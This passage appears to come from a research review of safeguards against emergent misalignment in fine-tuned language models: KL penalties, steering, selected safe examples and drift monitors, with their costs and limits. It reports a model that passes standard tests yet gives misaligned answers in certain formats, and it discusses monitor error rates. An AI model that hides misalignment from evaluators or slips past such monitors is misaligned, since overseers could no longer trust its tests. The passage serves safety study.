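The KL penalty and preventive steering nearly eliminated emergent misalignment, but each made one harmless task almost impossible to learn. This is in effect a false alarm, except that the customer gets a model that has failed to learn and no message explaining why. The KL penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, so the arithmetic result may be an extreme case.

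Adding selected safe examples to the training data gave the best overall results. To choose them, Kaczér and colleagues compared an aligned model's loss on each candidate answer with the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, and preferred answers to which the misaligned models assigned much lower probability. None of those models had trained on the dataset under test. The examples add 5% to the training data, so the method uses about as much compute as the drift monitor. Scoring 10,000 candidates took an estimated 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for the 100 fine-tuning jobs that would share them.

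The KL penalty needs an extra forward pass through the original model for every training batch. This would add 11% to training compute by Kaczér and colleagues' own ratio and 33% to 50% by the operation counts used above, so their further claim that the overhead is negligible is doubtful.

Each result for misaligned answers comes from a single run, and the selected examples worked less well on a larger model. With 5% added to Qwen2.5-32B's data, between 4% and 8% of answers were still misaligned after training on the three kinds of bad advice, and it took 50% extra data to bring the rate below 0.5%. The safeguard also leaves the narrow behaviour intact by design. The 7-billion-parameter model still gave bad answers to about half of medical questions, which is acceptable for a customer who wants bad answers for teaching but leaves patients who ask the model for advice unprotected.

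These results also don't show that the model still refuses requests it refused before. The study didn't measure refusals, and the selection method drops examples of them because they made answers less coherent.

The safe examples might also conceal misalignment instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation, a mixture close to the one used here. The model passed the usual tests but gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time when asked for Python strings. They did not try specially selected examples. Kaczér and colleagues asked held-out questions from each training domain, but used them to measure the narrow behaviour that the safeguard is meant to preserve. They also put each general question in three formats but reported one combined rate, so their results don't show whether selecting the examples avoids the problem.

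A provider could combine a safeguard with a drift monitor, but it would have to collect a new benign reference with the safeguard switched on. A successful safeguard would also lower the share of the monitor's alarms that are correct. If the safeguard prevented 18 of the 20 dangerous jobs, a detector with the agent's error rates would catch one of the remaining two and still flag 100 harmless ones.
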